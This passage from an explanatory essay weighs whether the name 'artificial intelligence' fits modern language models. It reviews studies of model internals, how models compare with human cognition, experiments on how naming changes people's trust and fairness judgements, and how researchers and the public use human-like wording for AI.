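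They consider the objection that the human brain also does many things at once, and reply that people's abilities still go together reliably enough for us to treat each person as having a single understanding. This reply concedes that parallel processing, though it makes Claude different from a schoolbook, doesn't by itself make Claude different from a brain. To show that difference, researchers would have to compare the model's paths with what happens in people's heads when they add.

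### Where models resemble people

Some of the steps researchers find inside models resemble human thinking. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". Most people would probably go through Texas as well. Claude also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which someone who knows Texas well might share. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable steps in Llama 3.1 8B, where small groups of neurons linked a city to its state.

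The most ambitious evidence of likeness comes from Centaur, a model designed to predict what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues built it by further training a large version of Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 experiments. For example, an experiment in which someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines becomes a text that lists each choice and its result, and the model learns to predict the next choice. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that the records contain 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people.

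Centaur predicted people's choices better than models that psychologists had built for the individual tasks. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), it also did better than the original Llama, including on tasks outside its training data. The result on those tasks rules out the simplest explanation, that Centaur had only memorised how people behave in 160 experiments.

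Accurately predicting people's choices doesn't show that Centaur thinks as they do. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", without the thinking behind it. Centaur's makers also deliberately made it resemble people by training it on human choices. The comparison with Llama matters more for the imitation claim. If ordinary language models were already close copies of human decision-making, training on ten million more examples should have made little difference.

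The same difficulty affects comparisons of internal workings. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's internal representations seemed to become more like human patterns of behaviour during training, but criticises inferring similar mechanisms from similar behaviour. Neuroscientists have made related comparisons between language models and brains. They scan people who are reading or listening, give a model the same sentences, and test whether the numbers inside the model can predict the scans. The numbers often do so to some degree. But any system that follows a sentence has to keep track of its topic and grammar, and two systems can carry the same information and use it quite differently.

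Models and people also share some mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone has changed a crucial detail, or accept a question's false premise. People do this too. When the researchers asked four people about an event that had never happened, three named a real treaty. Such mistakes are unsurprising in a model trained to continue text in the usual way, and people may make them for a similar reason when they read quickly and expect the usual question.

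### Easy pictures and hard theorems

*Humanity's First Exam* mainly tests how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of several mugs of coffee and has to count the mugs in the foreground that have no steam. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 such questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all. They kept a question only if at least three out of four people answered it correctly.

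The researchers tested 18 models and asked each one every question six times. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. When these models had to answer a question and its three variants correctly four times each, their average fell to about 86 per cent. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 per cent.

Visual mistakes accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture and miscounting objects. The figure is partly due to the make-up of the test, as 58 per cent of the questions included a picture. Kelly and colleagues had also chosen questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the results don't measure how often models misread pictures in general. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

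The people in the study got 91 per cent of the original questions right, less than the best models achieved on a single try, so the results don't show that people are simply better at these questions. Each person also answered each question only once, and we don't know how many would have given sixteen correct answers in a row.

People and models differ more clearly in which kinds of question they answer most accurately. Kelly and colleagues compared people's accuracy on a larger set of 315 questions with the models' accuracy on the final set. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76 per cent) and best on pictures (84 per cent), while the models did best on the mathematical ones (98 per cent) and worst on pictures (83 per cent). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and machine accuracy was −0.64, on a scale where −1 would mean exactly opposite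 rankings. Because the two sets of questions were different, only the order of the categories is comparable, but a close copy of human ability should still have given a positive correlation.

The contrast is extreme for the most advanced work. Kelly and colleagues list, among the recent achievements of language models, a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The original hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a special case. They also list verified progress, made with the help of AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. We would be very surprised if a mathematician who could do such work had trouble counting mugs.

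Training may explain some of this. Mathematics exists largely in writing, and a computer can check many of its answers, so it suits both stages of training. People seldom write down how many mugs on a table are steaming, because anyone who is there can see. Extra written reasoning also helps much more with mathematics than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its reliability rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on pictures. A model that misreads a picture can carry the error through the rest of its reasoning.

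### Origin, method and ability

"Copy of human intelligence" is most accurate as a description of where language models come from. They learn their vocabulary, facts, decimal numbers and style of explanation from people, and the first stage of training teaches them to match what people wrote. Reinforcement learning reduces this human influence but doesn't remove it.

The phrase goes well beyond the evidence as a description of method. Claude's route through Texas looks human, but its route to 95 does not look like anything taught in schools, and researchers have traced only a small part of what any model does. The phrase is also misleading as a description of ability. The best models do many of the things people do, but their strengths and weaknesses differ from ours, so a buyer who expected a copy of a person would misjudge how they perform with both theorems and mugs.

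The fact that current systems learned from human writing supports the name less than it seems to, because something that learns by imitation is not necessarily an imitation. Children learn to speak largely by copying the people around them, and people don't call their speech fake. The name is also decades older than this kind of training, and it already covered theorem provers, which did not learn from human writing. If "artificial" meant "copied from people", it would suit the first stage of ChatGPT's training but would be wrong for much of the field that McCarthy named.

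## Experiments on how names change people's judgements

An inaccurate name for machines can be harmless if people judge the machines by what they do. Several teams have tested whether the wording alone changes how people judge a system, and they have measured trust most often.

### Ten names for one kind of system

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, compared ten terms that researchers had used for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. In the first of two online studies, 397 native English speakers, most of them British, each saw only one term, so about forty people judged each. They rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "artificial intelligence has intentions" or "a computer program has intentions", without reading a description of any system.

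The statements covered six properties. Tangibility meant that the term brought a clear picture or shape to mind, and the human-like traits included free will, beliefs, desires and emotions. The average ratings were:

| Term | Human-like traits | Competence | Complexity | Controllability | Familiarity | Tangibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.98 | 2.89 |
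| Decision support system | 2.33 | 3.45 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| Machine learning | 2.09 | 3.69 | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.79 | 2.15 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.66 | 3.69 | 3.26 | 2.41 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 | 3.68 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.43 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.85 | 3.82 | 3.93 | 2.54 | 3.46 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.71 | 3.19 | 3.64 | 3.46 | 2.65 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 | 3.51 | 3.91 | 3.80 | 2.91 |
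| Technical system | 1.74 | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.54 | 2.50 |
| Computer | 1.65 | 4.23 | 3.25 | 4.22 | 4.34 | 4.19 |

"Artificial intelligence" got the highest score for human-like traits, 2.39, which was significantly higher than every other term except "decision support system". That score is still below the middle of the scale, so people mostly disagreed that AI has a mind, though less firmly than they did for computers. They also thought AI was harder to control than a robot, a computer or a computer program.

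"Artificial intelligence" scored significantly higher on competence than "algorithm", "machine learning" and three other terms. This would be surprising if "artificial" made people expect a sham, although someone could think the intelligence is fake and still find the product useful. Each group saw a different term, so the study can't separate the effect of "artificial" from the effect of "intelligence".

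The choice of term accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in familiarity, but only 18 per cent in competence and 14 per cent in human-like traits. Participants also compared the system with a person on thirteen tasks, and the choice of term made no significant difference to these comparisons. On average, they preferred the machine for forecasting the weather and the person for diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the mention of a person led participants to treat all ten terms as meaning "not a human".

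### Fairness and trust at work

For their second study, Langer and colleagues borrowed two short stories from an earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a system in a factory tells an employee called Chris which machine part to check, using records of how often parts have worn out. In the other, a system judges Chris's work at a customer service centre from the content and tone of his calls. Of the 622 participants, 533 read that one of six kinds of system had made the decision, and the other 89 read that a manager had. All participants rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it, from 1 to 7.

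| Who decides | Factory: fairness | Factory: trust | Calls: fairness | Calls: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.96 | 5.38 | 5.80 | 4.61 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 5.56 | 4.60 | 4.05 | 3.67 |
| Algorithm | 5.73 | 4.73 | 3.74 | 3.06 |
| Automated system | 5.89 | 4.86 | 3.41 | 2.77 |
| Robot | 5.67 | 5.14 | 3.38 | 3.04 |
| Computer program | 5.91 | 5.28 | 3.15 | 2.66 |
| Artificial intelligence | 5.62 | 4.94 | 3.00 | 2.48 |

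When the system judged Chris's calls, "artificial intelligence" got the lowest ratings for both trust and fairness. "Sophisticated statistical model" scored about a point higher on each, and "algorithm" scored higher by somewhat less. "Robot" scored significantly higher than "artificial intelligence" on trust but not on fairness. In the factory, though, "sophisticated statistical model" dropped from the highest of the six terms to the lowest. Renaming a company's AI a statistical model might therefore win employees' trust in one department but not in another.

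The task mattered far more than the name. People rated the decision by "artificial intelligence" 2.6 points fairer in the factory than at the call centre. The names made no significant difference to a third measure, which combined seven questions about the procedure, such as whether it was consistent, unbiased and open to appeal. Langer and colleagues think a name may raise some of these answers and lower others, so the effects cancel out. Alternatively, some of the differences in fairness and trust, which were each measured with one question, may have been due to chance.

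The choice of name could still change a researcher's conclusion. Lee, who had called her system an "algorithm", found no significant difference between people's trust in the system and in a manager to assign work. In the new study, participants trusted the manager significantly more than "artificial intelligence" or an "algorithm", but not significantly more than a "robot" or a "computer program". However, "robot" and "artificial intelligence" were only 0.2 points apart and just happened to fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

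### Human-like and mechanical sales pitches

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, varied whole product descriptions. They invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two self-driving vehicles, and wrote two short pitches for each. One pitch described the product in human terms, for instance as deciding, having neurons or telling its users things, and the other avoided such language. A personal assistant called Cameron was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other.

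In each pair of products, the 954 participants saw one described in human-like language and the other in mechanical language, and chose between them. Which product got which wording was random. If human-like language increased trust, people should have chosen a product more often when it had the human-like wording.

Overall, people showed no clear preference for products described in human-like terms. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, they chose the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51 per cent. The share was the same when they were asked which product would give its users better results. Bender, one of the researchers, is a long-standing critic of such language, so the team had no obvious reason to want this result.

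A few kinds of product were exceptions. People somewhat preferred the human-like pitches for personal assistants and for systems that recommend hobbies or investments. In the first round, they preferred the mechanical pitches for drones. Inie and colleagues then ran a second round in which each product got a different type of human-like language. People still preferred the human-like pitches for personal assistants, so that preference seems to have depended more on the product than on the type of human-like wording. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the human-like pitches, while people over 65 strongly preferred the mechanical ones. But these groups had only 26 and 37 members, and there is no obvious reason for tastes to reverse at 66.

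The design made it difficult for wording to have much influence, because the two products in a pair did different things and many participants chose on that basis. One wrote that they would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people. Someone who feels that way will pick the lorry over the passenger vehicle however the pitches are worded. The experiment also measured a preference between two products, so it could have missed an effect that increased trust in both.

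Some of the written comments suggest that wording did matter, in a way the researchers had not planned. One participant, who had read the mechanical pitch for Cameron, would trust it with their data "more than any AI", not realising that "automatic pattern matching" was AI. Another expected a legal product to be more accurate because they thought it didn't use neural networks, which the mechanical pitch had called "weighted networks". The plainer wording was meant to prevent misunderstandings, but it left these readers knowing less about what they were choosing.

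### Expectations before and after use

Unlike the studies above, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) let people try the system they were judging. Participants planned a trip by chatting with what they believed was a bot, but trained workers typed the replies, without knowing what each participant had been told about the bot. Four groups had each read a different description of the bot, which said it was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", an "inexperienced teenager" or a "toddler". A fifth group read no such description. The first experiment had 140 participants, about 28 in each group.

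Before the chat, people expected the bot to be easier to use if its description suggested competence. They gave it an average of 3.10 out of 5, compared with 2.41 for bots described as a toddler or a teenager. After the chat, the competent-sounding bots scored lower than the others, at 3.58 against 4.02. People were also more willing to go on using a bot described as a toddler or a teenager (4.25 against 3.42). Khadpe and colleagues' explanation is that people judged the service against their expectations, so the same service looked better after a modest description. In another of their experiments, however, competent-sounding descriptions made more people want to try the system.

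The effect of a name can depend on when researchers measure it. Langer and colleagues' participants associated "artificial intelligence" with fairly high competence, so the name might attract users and then disappoint them. But "toddler" conveys much more than an adjective does, and the workers operating the bot were good at their job. A modest name may do little for a system that performs badly, because the system won't pleasantly surprise its users.

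Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, measured how much of a mind people see in language models. They divided 470 Americans without specialist knowledge into four groups. Three groups each watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the fourth saw no video. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of forty mental capacities.

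People who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings for cognitive abilities such as reasoning and remembering, with an average of 5.00 compared with 4.47 for everyone else. Their average was also higher, at 2.15 compared with 1.62, for a group of capacities that the researchers labelled emotional but that also included free will and self-awareness. Ratings for bodily capacities did not differ. The video had mentioned five of the forty capacities, but the difference remained when the researchers left those out.

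People who had seen the tool video trusted language models' answers more than people who had seen the companion video, although the companion video had led people to see more of a mind in the models. An experimenter who measured only trust would have concluded that the companion video portrayed the models less favourably.

In August 2025, nine months after the first experiment, Chen and colleagues repeated it with 604 new participants and found the same effect on the capacities people attributed to language models. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, whichever video they had seen. But half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, and people who had seen the machine video accepted those less often, 57 per cent of the time compared with 62 per cent for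 all participants. Using Theta also weakened the companion video's effect. Viewers of that video who used Theta before rating language models' cognitive abilities rated them 5.41, while those who did the ratings first rated them 5.83.

These results are only indirect evidence about names, because the companion video also described language models as social partners with intentions of their own, which a product label doesn't do. If several minutes of video move the emotional ratings by half a point and leave them near the bottom of the scale, reading one word once will probably move them less. However, people see the name "artificial intelligence" every day, not just once like the video.

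### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists have done more research on whether a single word can change how people reason about other subjects, and they still disagree. In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what the city should do, 74 per cent of the beast group suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of the virus group. The rest mostly suggested social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3 per cent of the students named the metaphor as an influence.

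A second experiment changed only one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was still 71 to 54 per cent. The words had no effect when people only thought of a synonym for one of them before reading a version without a metaphor. In two further experiments, people chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. The metaphor influenced their choice when it opened the report but not when it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor works by shaping how people take in what they read next. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports that the effect also appeared when people chose from a list of policies.

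Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, did not find the effect. The rest of the paragraph contained other metaphors, such as "defense systems" that had "weakened", which might also have influenced readers, so they tested a version without them as well. They added a third group, which read that crime was a "problem". In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's opinions both before and after reading.

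Each participant scored 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of their two favourite policies involved enforcement. In the last and largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Removing the other metaphors made no difference. Reading about crime did change people's minds. In the Dutch experiment, for example, the average rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards, by about the same amount for all three words.

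Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people's view of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated these programmes 59 in 2011 but 37 by 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, they found the metaphor's effect in the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment.

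A result that appears only after someone moves an answer from one category to the other is not very convincing, even with a good reason for the move. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment that left out neighbourhood watch and asked 521 participants to choose between street patrols and school reform. They found the effect again. They also objected that "problem" is not a neutral comparison, because it differs from "beast" in vividness and in how severe it makes crime sound.

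The effect may well be real but small, and easy to lose with a slight change of method. That would make it hard to predict the effect of "artificial" from that of "beast". "Beast" suggests a remedy, since people know what to do with a dangerous animal, whereas "artificial" doesn't obviously suggest one. The objection about neutral words applies to AI too, because a plain alternative such as "computer program" also has associations.

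### One reading by people who already know the name

Most of these experiments gave people a few sentences or a few minutes of video and asked for their judgement straight away. They can show whether a name can affect a first impression, but not whether years of hearing the name would strengthen or weaken the effect.

The participants had also heard of AI long before they took part. When they rated a decision by "artificial intelligence" as unfair, they may have been thinking of news reports about biased software or of a chatbot that had annoyed them. In that case, the low rating reflects AI's reputation and has little to do with the words themselves. If the field had been called "synthetic intelligence" since 1955, that phrase might have the same reputation today. A new name could therefore do well in an experiment simply because nobody yet associates it with bad experiences.

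Reputations change as well. Langer and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT's release, when participants found "algorithm" more familiar than "artificial intelligence". Chen and colleagues found that the average rating of language models' cognitive abilities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between November 2024 and August 2025.

None of the researchers asked participants who is to blame when a system does harm, or whether anyone should care how people treat it. Khadpe and colleagues came closest to the second question by asking how likely participants would be to help the AI. They combined the answers with those to a question about cooperating with it, and found that people were more willing if its description had suggested warmth or low competence. But people can want to help a travel bot described as being like a toddler without thinking that it matters morally.

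### Testing "artificial" against other adjectives

People who want to replace "artificial" often suggest another adjective before "intelligence", but none of the experiments above tested such a change. Langer and colleagues compared ten terms, but "synthetic", "silicon" and "alien" were not among them, and no two terms differed only in the adjective before "intelligence".

A suitable experiment could give five groups the same description of a system, including examples of what it had done well and badly, but call it "artificial", "synthetic", "silicon", "alien" or "machine" intelligence depending on the group. Participants would say whether the system was really intelligent, whether it was an imitation of human intelligence and how far they would rely on it. They would also divide the blame for a harmful mistake between the system, its makers and its user, and say whether the makers should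 investigate if the system reported being in distress.

The groups would have to be large. A standard estimate of the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

- **n** is the number of people in each group.
- **d** is the difference between two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary.
- **1.96** limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent.
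- **0.84** gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

With about forty people per group, as in Langer and colleagues' studies, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.63 standard deviations (d = 0.63). The gap in judged fairness between "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" at the call centre was about that large. Changing one adjective would probably have a smaller effect. Detecting a d of 0.2 would take about 390 people per group. Comparing "artificial" with four other words also raises the risk of a false positive. Correcting for this raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 2.50 standard errors, and the sample to about 560 people per group, or 2,800 across the five groups.

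"Silicon intelligence" may seem interesting just because it is unfamiliar. To test this, the researchers could repeat the experiment with a noun that is new to everyone in this setting, comparing "artificial reasoner" with "synthetic reasoner". If "artificial" lowered the ratings there too, the word itself would be the likely cause. If it lowered them only before "intelligence", the reputation of AI would be a better explanation. The researchers could also ask the same questions again after participants had used the system under its assigned name for a month, since Khadpe and colleagues' results reversed after a single chat.

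Researchers should also run such an experiment in several countries, because a word like "alien" might not have the same effect in each. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Spatola and colleagues in which people judged scenes of humans interacting with robots. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger beliefs in spirits were more likely to attribute thought to robots, but no more likely to attribute emotion to them. Among Western participants, the pattern was reversed.

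The name that earns the most trust or sympathy may not be the best, because people can trust a bad system or feel sorry for one that has no feelings. Experiments should therefore test whether a name helps people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones. Each participant could judge two systems under the same name, one reliable and one that often contradicts itself. The machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiment helped in this way, since its viewers accepted fewer contradictory answers without becoming more suspicious of consistent ones. If "synthetic" had a similar effect, that would be a much better reason to adopt it than if it raised the ratings of both systems equally.

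## How researchers, the public and training texts describe AI

Outside experiments, people usually see the term "artificial intelligence" alongside descriptions of systems that learn, struggle, decide or hallucinate. These verbs may do more than the name to make a machine sound human. Researchers have counted such wording in scientific papers and asked members of the public how they picture AI.

### Counting human-like sentences

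Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, built their measure on a habit of English grammar. We usually call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". They take a sentence about a machine, blank out the machine's name, and have a language model called RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, calculate how likely each pronoun is in the gap. The score is

A = ln(P(human) / P(non-human))

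- **P(human)** is the total probability of "he", "she", "him" and "her".
- **P(non-human)** is the total probability of "it" and "its".
- **ln** is the natural logarithm, so a score of 0 means that both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. A score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely.

One of their examples is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." Suppose that, with "The machine learning model" blanked out, RoBERTa gives human pronouns a probability of 0.30 in that position and non-human ones 0.10. The score is ln 3, or about 1.1. For "___ runs on a single graphics card", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.40, which gives a score of about −3.

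Most technical writing is closer to the second sentence. In a random sample that the researchers checked by hand, the average score was −3.28, or odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of "it". Without seeing the scores, two of the researchers also marked 400 sentences as human-like or not. The sentences they marked as human-like were more likely to score above average.

The measure can still be wrong. One high-scoring sentence begins "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". Its writer was warning readers against treating the machine as a person, but we also say that people "don't actually think".

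Cheng and colleagues scored about a million sentences containing words such as "algorithm", "system" and "model". Most came from the abstracts of 601,964 papers in computer science and statistics and 55,185 in computational linguistics, all from 2007 or later. Average scores rose in both collections, with a correlation between year and score of 0.54 in the larger and 0.63 in the smaller, where 1 would mean a rise every year. Language models scored higher than other software but lower than people.

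Some of the rise is due to a change in what researchers study. Among the ten largest fields in the bigger collection, only machine learning's wording became more human-like, and that field also produced a growing share of the papers. "Learn" is one of the verbs typical of high-scoring sentences, and it is hard to write about machine learning without it. Subject matter doesn't explain everything, though, since papers on statistical methods use many of the same tools but have some of the lowest scores.

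*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, by Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng, uses a simpler count, which includes any abstract with at least one sentence that scores above 0.

| Abstracts | Number | Period | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 158,847 | January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those about language models | Part of the above | Same | Over 40% | 48% |
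| Computational linguistics | 41,836 | 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

A longer abstract is more likely to be counted, so the share could rise just because abstracts got longer. The percentages also differ greatly between the two collections, even for neighbouring years, so the direction of change within each collection is more informative than their size. But both ways of counting show an increase.

### Assumptions behind the wording

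Ibrahim and Cheng care more about the assumptions they think come with the words than about the words themselves. For example, developers usually split text into words and parts of words, which seems natural to a human reader. But this makes models sensitive to spelling mistakes and less efficient in some languages than in others. Feeding models the raw bytes that computers use to store text could avoid both problems.

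Tests are another example. Exams written for people can miss faults that people don't have, and an examiner who thinks of a model as a student has little reason to check for them. Ibrahim and Cheng cite work by McCoy and colleagues, who found that even models built for reasoning make errors that depend on how probable a task or an example is in ordinary text.

They make a similar argument about "sycophancy", the usual word for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Someone who sees it as a character flaw may try to fix it with prompts about independence. Because chatbots look like messaging apps, people also write to them as they would to a colleague, although a more structured request often works better.

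These examples show that other approaches exist and sometimes work well. They are weaker evidence that researchers neglected those approaches because they thought of models in human terms. The usual methods of cutting up text rely heavily on how often strings of letters occur together, and they often split words in places no reader would choose, so habit and convenience may explain their popularity just as well. Ibrahim and Cheng also accept that thinking of models in human terms has been productive. It helped inspire the instruction "think step by step", which improved models' answers to difficult questions. They want researchers to use other ways of thinking alongside it.

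### What Americans compare AI to

Researchers are a small and unusual group. For Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, the question was how the American public pictures AI. They recruited 12,933 people online between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months, and asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works". After removing unusable answers, including some that looked as though ChatGPT had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors. They sorted most of these into twenty groups, including the following:

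| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Less common |
| Assistant | 8% | More common |
| Robot | 8% | More common |
| Computer | 7% | Less common |
| Mirror | 4% | Less common |
| Teacher | 3% | More common |
| Friend | 2% | More common |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

The "mirror" group, which covers things that reflect or mimic people, is the closest match to the idea of a copy, and it was small and shrinking. If the name made people think mainly of a copy, we might expect many answers of this kind. Some people who said "brain" or "robot" may also have had a copy in mind. But tools, search engines and libraries don't imitate anyone, and "assistant" usually means a person who does a job, not a copy of a person.

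The researchers also scored each metaphor for human-likeness, using a version of AnthroScore. "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. The researchers measured warmth and competence with software that compared each answer's meaning with lists of words that people associate with those qualities. Average warmth rose by 41 per cent and competence fell by 8 per cent.

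Those last two figures are hard to interpret. The warmth scale runs from −1 to 1, so a small move from 0.10 to 0.14 would be a rise of 40 per cent. The scoring method also misrated some answers, such as "It grinds my gears", a complaint about something annoying, which it scored as warm. Averages over thousands of answers can still be reliable despite such mistakes, and the growing popularity of "friend", "teacher" and "assistant" is evidence of the same trend that doesn't depend on the warmth scores.

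People whose metaphors described AI as warm or competent tended to trust it more, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, ethnicity and frequency of use together explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 per cent. Human-likeness was less closely linked to trust than warmth or competence, and the pattern varied between groups. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Older people also gave more human-like metaphors than younger people, but they trusted AI more.

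Each person answered only once, so the survey can't show whether seeing AI as a friend makes people trust it. Someone who already finds a chatbot reliable may be more likely to call it a friend. The period also began months after ChatGPT's release, when many people were moving from reading about AI to talking with it. A product that answers politely in full sentences could make "assistant" a more natural comparison than "computer", regardless of the names journalists and researchers used.

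### Borrowed words and useful ambiguity

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, trace AI's human-like vocabulary to the way new sciences borrow terms from neighbouring fields when they lack their own. AI took "neuron", "memory", "learning" and "attention" from the sciences of brain and mind, and those sciences took "encoding", "channel", "circuit" and "information processing" from computing and information theory. Floridi and Nobre worry that we now describe computers as brains and brains as computers, which makes the two seem more alike than they are.

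Floridi and Nobre's most detailed example is "attention". For a psychologist, it means giving priority to some signals over others, as we do when we follow one voice at a noisy party. In a language model, it is a calculation of how much weight each word in a passage gets when the model processes another word. Floridi and Nobre consider the similarities superficial. They also think that borrowed words prompt questions. Once engineers speak of machine learning, for example, it seems natural to ask whether machines learn as children do.

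They call the name "artificial intelligence" a marketing move and perhaps the most problematic borrowed term. They quote McCarthy in a 1973 debate broadcast by the BBC, where he said he invented the term because "we had to do something when we were trying to get money". That explanation supports Bender's view of the name more than his later accounts do, including the recollections he published in 1987. But he also said he had wanted to stop flying "false flags" and state the real goal, human-level intelligence. He thought Newell and Simon's "complex information processing" was neutral but didn't identify the field, because anyone could reply that their own information was complex too.

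Floridi and Nobre support their argument with lists of borrowed terms, two Wikipedia definitions of attention and episodes from the history of science. They don't count how often the terms occur or test whether readers misunderstand them. One of their examples suggests that the problem may fade. "Alcohol" comes from an Arabic word for a fine metallic powder that people used as eyeliner, but people no longer associate the word with make-up. Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform such language deliberately, but they expect meanings to adjust as knowledge improves.

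*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that strategic polysemy, the double meaning of words such as "agent", lasts because it is useful to speakers. The paper calls the form it takes in AI "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting". A speaker uses a word that makes the public think of something impressive, and can fall back on a modest technical definition if anyone objects.

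They cite the paper that popularised step-by-step prompting as an example. Its title says that the method "elicits reasoning", although the text leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". Companies similarly advertise "agents" that plan, decide and work towards goals. LaCroix and colleagues describe the same products as programs that repeatedly generate text, call other software and store the results until they reach a stopping point.

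Dramatic words help researchers seem original, companies sell products and journalists write headlines, so these words spread even if nobody intends to mislead. LaCroix and colleagues still hold researchers responsible, because researchers can foresee how the public will understand a word like "hallucination". They revive 1970s advice from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who objected to programmers naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He suggested using a meaningless label such as "G0034" instead, so that programmers would have to show that the program understood anything.

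LaCroix and colleagues quote papers, advertisements and headlines as evidence, and analyze who benefits from ambiguous terms. They also cite a study by Tully and colleagues, which found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and suggested that companies might gain by marketing to them. This shows that a company could have a motive to keep its products mysterious. But LaCroix and colleagues don't measure whether ambiguous terms attract more funding or leave readers with false beliefs.

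They also tend to treat the technical description as accurate and the everyday meaning as exaggeration. That is fair for "hallucination", since a model that invents a reference isn't having a false perception, but it is more debatable for "reasoning". A person who says that a model reasoned its way to a proof may mean it literally, and describing the program as a loop that generates text doesn't show that they are wrong.

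Borrowing explains where words like "neuron" came from, and self-interest might explain why some of them spread so fast. Cheng and colleagues found that news headlines about research papers scored higher for human-likeness than the papers' abstracts, as we would expect if dramatic wording attracts readers. But high-scoring sentences also tend to be shorter and more conversational, so part of the difference may be headline style. A better test would compare how the same researchers describe the same system in their private notes, a grant application and a press release. If the human-like wording increased with the size of the reward, self-interest would be the more likely explanation.

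### What models learn from texts about AI

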